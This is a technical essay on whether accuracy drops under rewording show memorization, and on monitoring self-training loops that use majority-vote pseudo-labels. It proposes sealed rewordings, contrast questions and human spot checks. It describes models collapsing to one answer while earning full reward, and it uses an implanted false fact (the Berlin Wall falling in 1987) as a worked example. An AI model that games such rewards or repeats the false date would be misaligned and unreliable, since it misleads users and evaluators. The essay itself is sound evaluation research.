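Memorization may explain why a model's accuracy drops on reworded benchmark questions, as several studies suggest, but the drop alone is weak evidence of it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and a second version that described the key people or things without naming them.

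| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

Two models did better on the paraphrases, which would count against memorization, but neither result is reliable. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong reasoning model but scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, so the scoring probably missed many of its answers. The GPT-4o figure conflicts with the paper's results by subject, which give the six models an average of 66.0% on the original wording, while the table above implies 61.5%. If the other four models' scores are right, the two GPT-4o models averaged about 69% on the originals and scored around 12 points lower on the paraphrases.

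The link to memorization is no firmer. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and counted 13.8% as exposed. They argue that the subjects with the most exposure, law and ethics, had the largest losses, 19.8 points each on the indirect versions. But the highest exposure rates they cite are for neighboring subjects such as accounting and philosophy, and each rate is based on nine questions. The indirect versions may also simply be harder, because the model first has to work out what the description refers to.

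Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that paraphrasing about 600 ARC questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. Most of the changed results went from right to wrong, but a sizeable minority went from wrong to right. He did not check whether the questions had appeared in the models' training data, and some paraphrases added or omitted information.

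Memorization of the original wording can't explain answers that change from wrong to right when a question is reworded. Such gains are common. Faghih and colleagues' results, for example, imply that GPT-4.1 got at least 9% of the TruthfulQA questions right only after a rewording. Near ties between a model's candidate answers explain changes in both directions, and either memorization or damaged paraphrases could then make losses more common than gains.

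A control group of unpublished questions would help separate memorization from sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model loses 8 points when a tester rewords public questions, and 7 points when the tester rewords equally difficult unpublished ones. At most about one point of the loss is then due to the model having seen the public questions. A model that loses no points may still have memorized the answers, because Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained models on reworded questions and found that the memorized answers survived a change of wording.

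### Does training on self-generated text increase recitation?

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on its own text can, in some settings, weaken its memorization of pretraining data. They had models generate about 5 million tokens of text without any prompt and then trained each model on its own text 40 times over. To measure memorization, they gave two Pythia models, whose pretraining data is public, the first 50 tokens of each of 40,000 passages from that data and counted how often the models completed a passage word for word.

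| Model | Text passages recited | Code passages recited |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 184 → close to 0 | 1,900 → 950 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 540 → 34 | 2,660 → 1,390 |

These are approximate counts at the higher of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model). The paper's abstract gives a drop of over 95%, which roughly matches the drop for text passages, but code made up most of what the models recited, so the total fell by only about 55%. The larger model also gained about 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.5 on HellaSwag, while the smaller one improved at first and then got worse. At the lower learning rate, the larger model's recitation and benchmark scores hardly changed.

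The result is good evidence that training on self-generated text does not necessarily strengthen memorized strings. It is much weaker evidence about memorized answers, because a model can lose the exact words of a passage and still give the same answer to a question about it. The recitation test covered only the original pretraining text, so it could not show whether the models had memorized the new text after 40 passes. The new text also had no templates or pseudo-labels, unlike the data used in consistency training.

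Other models benefited less evenly. A small Qwen model trained on its own text improved at reasoning, mathematics and code. A small Llama model gained only on some multiple-choice tests, did not improve at mathematics and became clearly worse at code.

### Stricter tests, with one false fact

A contrast question looks almost like another question but has a different correct answer. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. If she eats five eggs instead, the answer is $14. A model that has memorized "18" will answer any rewording of the original correctly but get this version wrong. The tester can detect this without knowing either answer, as long as they know the two differ.

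Benchmarks sometimes contain such pairs by accident. Yang, Chiang and colleagues show two MMLU questions on group theory that have the same layout and the same four options, each marking two statements true or false. The right answer to one is "True, True". In the other, the second statement is that every group of order 42 has a subgroup of order 8, which is false because 8 does not divide 42. String matching wrongly flagged the pair as duplicates, and a model that relied on surface similarity could make the same mistake.

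The table shows the replies we would expect on the stricter tests from a model that knew the correct date of the Berlin Wall before it was trained on the false one.

| Test | Question | Memorized string | Memorized answer | Usable fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1987 | 1987 | 1987 |
| Rewording | When did the Berlin Wall come down? | 1989 | 1987 | 1987 |
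| Contrast question | In what year did the Berlin Wall go up? | 1961 | 1961, or 1987 if the model ignores the last words | 1961 |
| Reversed question | Which wall came down in 1987? | No answer | No answer | The Berlin Wall |
| Implied question | Was the Wall still standing during the 1988 Olympics? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Further step | How many years did the Wall stand? | 28 | 28 | 26 |

The last two rows can expose a memorized answer without an answer key. A model that gives 1987 for the fall, 1961 for the building and 28 years for the time between has contradicted itself, since 1961 + 28 = 1989. The contradiction doesn't show which reply is wrong, and a mistake in the subtraction could also cause it. Models that reason in writing can pass this test more easily, because they can first write down the memorized date and then calculate with it. Questions that don't lead straight back to the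 trained one, such as the question about the Olympics, are therefore better tests.

Failing the reversed question is a poor sign of error, because models often fail it even when the original fact is true. The reversal also has to be valid, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses. "What happened in 1987?" has thousands of right answers, so a model can answer it correctly without mentioning the Wall.

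A usable false fact passes every test in the table. The model gives 1987 for the fall of the Berlin Wall and 26 years for the time since its construction in 1961, so its replies agree with one another. A tester might still find a conflict by asking about related facts that the training didn't change. For example, the model might still give George H. W. Bush as president when the Wall fell and 1989 as the year he took office, which conflicts with 1987. A false fact that contradicts many others leaves more such conflicts to find, which probably helps explain why the inverse cube law was harder to implant than a plausible false news event. If a false fact is plausible and has few connections to other facts, questioning the model may never reveal the error, and the tester has to check the fact against an outside source.

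## How can the test stay informative while a model trains on its own output?

Comparing a model's answers across rewordings stays informative during self-training only if the tester keeps some wordings out of the training and checks some answers against an outside source. In self-training, the model's most common answer to a question becomes the label for the next round. This trains the model to answer those questions consistently, so agreement can be high even while accuracy falls.

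### How the test becomes the training target

Most of the loops described here use reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn a reward more likely. A typical round has four steps.

1. The model answers each question many times.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. A reply earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. Training raises the probability of the rewarded replies, and the changed model starts the next round.

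When the pseudo-label is the majority answer, the average reward equals the share of answers that agree with the majority, which is also the warning signal. If 24 of 32 answers match, both are 0.75. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, call this share the model's "empirical accuracy", although it is calculated without the correct answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right.

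Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong majority. Either the model's most likely answer is wrong, or it is right but the sampled answers happened to favor another one. Collecting more answers helps only in the second case. On a question with two options, a model that is right 60% of the time produces a wrong majority 32% of the time with five answers and 2% of the time with 101. If it is right only 40% of the time, the same increase raises the chance of a wrong majority from 68% to 98%. Wang and colleagues conclude that, without outside supervision, developers generally can't tell when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

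### Loops in which accuracy fell

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 17,400 competition problems, using the model's own majority answers as labels. At first, its scores on other competitions rose about as fast as those of a copy trained on the correct answers. The scores peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while the reward jumped. By then, the model was giving the same final answer to nearly every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a similar collapse in a small Qwen model. On one problem, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and it earned the full reward both times.

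R-Zero is a loop in which the model also writes its own questions. It starts with two copies of one model. One writes mathematics problems and is rewarded most when the second copy's answers split evenly. The second trains on its own majority answers. The table shows four rounds with Qwen3 4B, which scored 42.57 before training. The last two columns are for a variant in which a single model played both roles. Google's Gemini supplied the reference answers for the labels.

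| Round | Correct labels, two copies | Mathematics score | Correct labels, one model | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.06 | 63.4% | 47.31 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.44 | 46.6% | 46.95 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.12 | 32.6% | 45.57 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.52 | 33.8% | 43.89 |

With two copies, the score rose for three rounds while the labels got steadily worse. Part of this decline came from harder questions, since the model from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. Huang and colleagues also found no level of label accuracy below which training always did harm. The model in the table still improved when half its labels were wrong, but a version with 0.6 billion parameters started to decline after a first round in which 70.6% of the labels were correct.

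Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds and compared it with their own version, R-Quest. R-Quest trains the model to reject invalid questions and gives the question writer no reward for repeating a type of problem. The untrained model scored 46.17 on their tests.

| After ten rounds | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 34.60 | 51.92 |
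| Correct majority answers on valid questions | 2.06% | 54.69% |

Invalid questions, such as ones with missing conditions, were part of the problem. In R-Zero's fifth round, only 39.5% of the questions the model wrote were valid. R-Zero keeps questions on which the answers agree moderately often, partly to remove badly posed ones, but only 27.6% of the questions it kept were valid. The filter probably lowered the share because it also drops questions on which nearly all the answers agree, and those tend to be valid. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same 1,273 questions, except that they repaired the 507 invalid ones for one copy. That copy scored 49.91 after training, compared with 46.54 for the other.

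These loops vote over repeated answers to a single wording. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, come closer to a rewording test because they vote over different versions of the same input. They drew each chart in eight styles, without changing the data or the right answer, and trained an image-reading model on its majority answer across the eight. They did this five times and tested the model on the chart types used in training and on two types left out of training.

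| Change after training, range over five runs | Trained chart types | Chart types kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority answer, in points | −3.6 to −21.2 | −10.4 to −27.2 |
| AUROC of agreement | −0.124 to −0.014 | +0.009 to +0.100 |

On chart types held out of training, agreement rose in every run while accuracy fell. Before training, the majority answer was on average 5.7 points more accurate than a single answer, but this did not make the training safe. The AUROC results are more encouraging for a tester, because agreement became a slightly better guide to errors on the held-out types, though a worse one on the trained types.

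The study used one model and artificial charts, and an earlier group reported gains from a similar recipe on nine benchmarks.

### Loops in which accuracy rose

Label-free training has had clear successes, though *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when it works as unsettled. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model's consistency and the accuracy of its pseudo-labels both rose over three rounds. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the average share of the majority answer rose from 0.68 to 0.81 on AMC, a set of competition problems. Majority answers also became 2.4 to 3.3 points more accurate on four hard benchmarks. That gain is better evidence of learning than a rise in single-answer accuracy, which a model can achieve just by giving its existing majority answers more often.

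Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on many individual problems falls. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each of 500 mathematics problems as models trained on their own majority answers. They count a problem as degraded if the model could solve it at first but its share of right answers on that problem then fell, and as learned if the model went from failing it to solving it.

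| Model | Accuracy | Degraded problems | Learned problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.9% → 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% → 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.9% → 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Llama's accuracy rose because the model became steadier on problems it could already solve, and this gain outweighed the losses. Lin and colleagues also tracked how often a problem's majority answer changed from one training step to the next. These changes became frequent early in training, then died out before the weaker models' accuracy visibly dropped. Fewer changes can therefore mean that a model has settled on wrong answers.

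Khanbayov and Kurban give a condition under which high agreement guarantees that the majority answer is right. If the most common wrong answer to a question never receives more than 1/L of all the wrong answers, a wrong majority can hold a share of at most 1/L, so any answer with a larger share must be right. When errors always split evenly between two wrong answers, L is 2 and any share above one half is enough. When all the errors are the same, L is 1 and no share is high enough. Among questions with a wrong majority, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, so even a share of 75% would have guaranteed little. Training on the majority answer pushes L closer to 1, because it gathers scattered wrong answers into one.

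### A monitoring procedure

The procedure below is for a developer who trains a model in rounds and keeps a fixed set of test questions out of the training loop. The set has to stay fixed because a loop that generates its own questions, as R-Zero does, may change their difficulty from round to round.

1. Before the first round, have people or a model from another developer write several wordings of each test question, and seal them. The loop can learn the habits of whatever wrote its training templates, so only wordings from elsewhere show whether the stability extends further. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a loop that also used rephrased questions kept its majority answers accurate where plain majority voting failed. Rewordings can thus improve the training, but once they are part of it they no longer serve as a test.
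2. Confirm that the versions that reach the model really differ. In Khanbayov and Kurban's study, a folder name with a space in it disabled one of two drawing programs, and the software silently drew every chart with the other. Agreement then looked like a worse warning signal than the model's own token probabilities for all three models. After the repair, it was better for two and tied for the third. A text pipeline that falls back on the original template when a file is missing would cause the same problem.
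3. Ask each question several times in one sealed wording as a repeat-sampling control. Self-training makes a model's answers less random, so flips can become rarer even if the wording matters as much as before.
4. Add contrast questions, and count how often the model gives the same answer to both members of a pair. A model that has learned to ignore part of the question will look stable under rewording but fail here.
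5. Compare the distribution of answers over all the questions with the distribution before training. If one final answer becomes far more common, the model may be collapsing. *TTRL* (2025) lists three measures that need no labels, namely the entropy of the answers, the share of the most common answer and the reward. All three look better as a model collapses, because each looks at one question at a time. (Fleiss' kappa does compare across questions.) If the model writes its own questions, track those too. In R-Zero, the five largest types of question grew from 17% to 69% of the training sample in five rounds.
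6. Draw a random sample of the answers that stayed the same in every sealed wording, and have a person check them against an outside source. Steps 1 to 5 look for change, sameness across questions or neglect of the question, and a stable error on a single question need not show any of these. The sample must be random, since a reviewer who picks suspicious answers will miss errors that look ordinary.

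Developers should also use a separate set of labeled questions to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding out 1% of their training problems, or about 174, was enough to stop near peak performance. They also kept training stable by taking all the labels from the original model, so the labels could not change as the model did.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 stable answers and finds 30 wrong, an error rate of 15%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion p from n checks, is

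(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 11% to 21%. At three minutes per answer, the check takes ten hours. Checking 800 answers would take forty hours and narrow the interval to about 13% to 18%, so halving the uncertainty costs four times the work. Even if all 200 answers are right, the true error rate could be nearly 2%.

Later rounds are cheaper if the reviewer returns to the same questions, since the right answers are already on file.

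### Two invented cases

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test questions. At first, the model's answer changes across the training templates for 30% of them, and across the sealed wordings for 30%. In the original wording, the model gets half of the 300 unstable questions and 10% of the 700 stable ones wrong, for a total of 150 + 70 = 220 errors.

| | Before training | Case A, after | Case B, after |
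|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, training templates | 30% | 8% | 8% |
| Flip rate, sealed wordings | 30% | 27% | 10% |
| Wrong among 200 checked stable answers | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 38 (19%) |

In case A, the model has learned to answer consistently in its training templates, but other wordings change its answers almost as often as before. A developer who looked only at the training templates would believe that the flip rate had fallen by almost three quarters. The sealed wordings still work as a warning signal, and more varied training templates might help.

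In case B, the answers really are more stable, but rewording now exposes fewer of the errors. Both flip rates have fallen, so a test of rewording alone would suggest a clear success. The hand check shows that the error rate among stable answers has risen by 9 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 16. If the model still gets half of the 100 unstable questions wrong, it now makes about 50 + 171 = 221 errors, practically the same number as before. Rewording could expose up to 150 errors at first and can now expose only about 50. The other 100 or so are now among the answers that look reliable.

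If the checked error rate had stayed at 10%, the total would have fallen to about 140 errors, and the training would have succeeded. The flip rates would have been the same, so only the hand check distinguishes this outcome from case B.

### What the procedure cannot do

The sealed wordings stop working as a test if they influence training. This can happen when a developer uses the sealed flip rate to choose between versions of the model, or when the outside writer's phrasings enter the training data. The sealed flip rate then falls for the same reason as the rate on the training templates, and case A looks like a success. Writing a few new wordings every few rounds can reveal this, since a model that has adapted to the old ones will flip more often on the new ones.

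The hand check will underestimate the error rate if the grader shares the model's errors. Suppose 30 of 200 stable answers are wrong and the grader makes the same mistake on half of them. The grader will then report 15 errors, a rate of 7.5% with an interval of about 5% to 12%, which excludes the true rate of 15%. A larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting the bias. The risk is greatest when the grader is another language model, but human graders can also share the model's misconceptions.

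In the R-Zero results, measured label accuracy may depend substantially on the grader. With GPT-4o as the reference, Huang and colleagues measured 79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds, while the figures with Gemini were 71.0%, 56.2% and 48.8%. The two sets of questions may also have differed, but gaps of 8 to 14 points are as large as some of the changes between rounds that a tester would want to detect.

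The check also estimates the error rate without identifying the wrong answers outside the sample. If 15% of 900 stable answers are wrong, there are about 135 errors, and the reviewer has found only 30 of them. The rate applies only to questions like those in the sample. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty, so an error rate measured on easy questions will be too low for hard ones. A topic that makes up 2% of the questions will supply about four of the 200 checked answers, too few to notice that the model gets most of that topic wrong.
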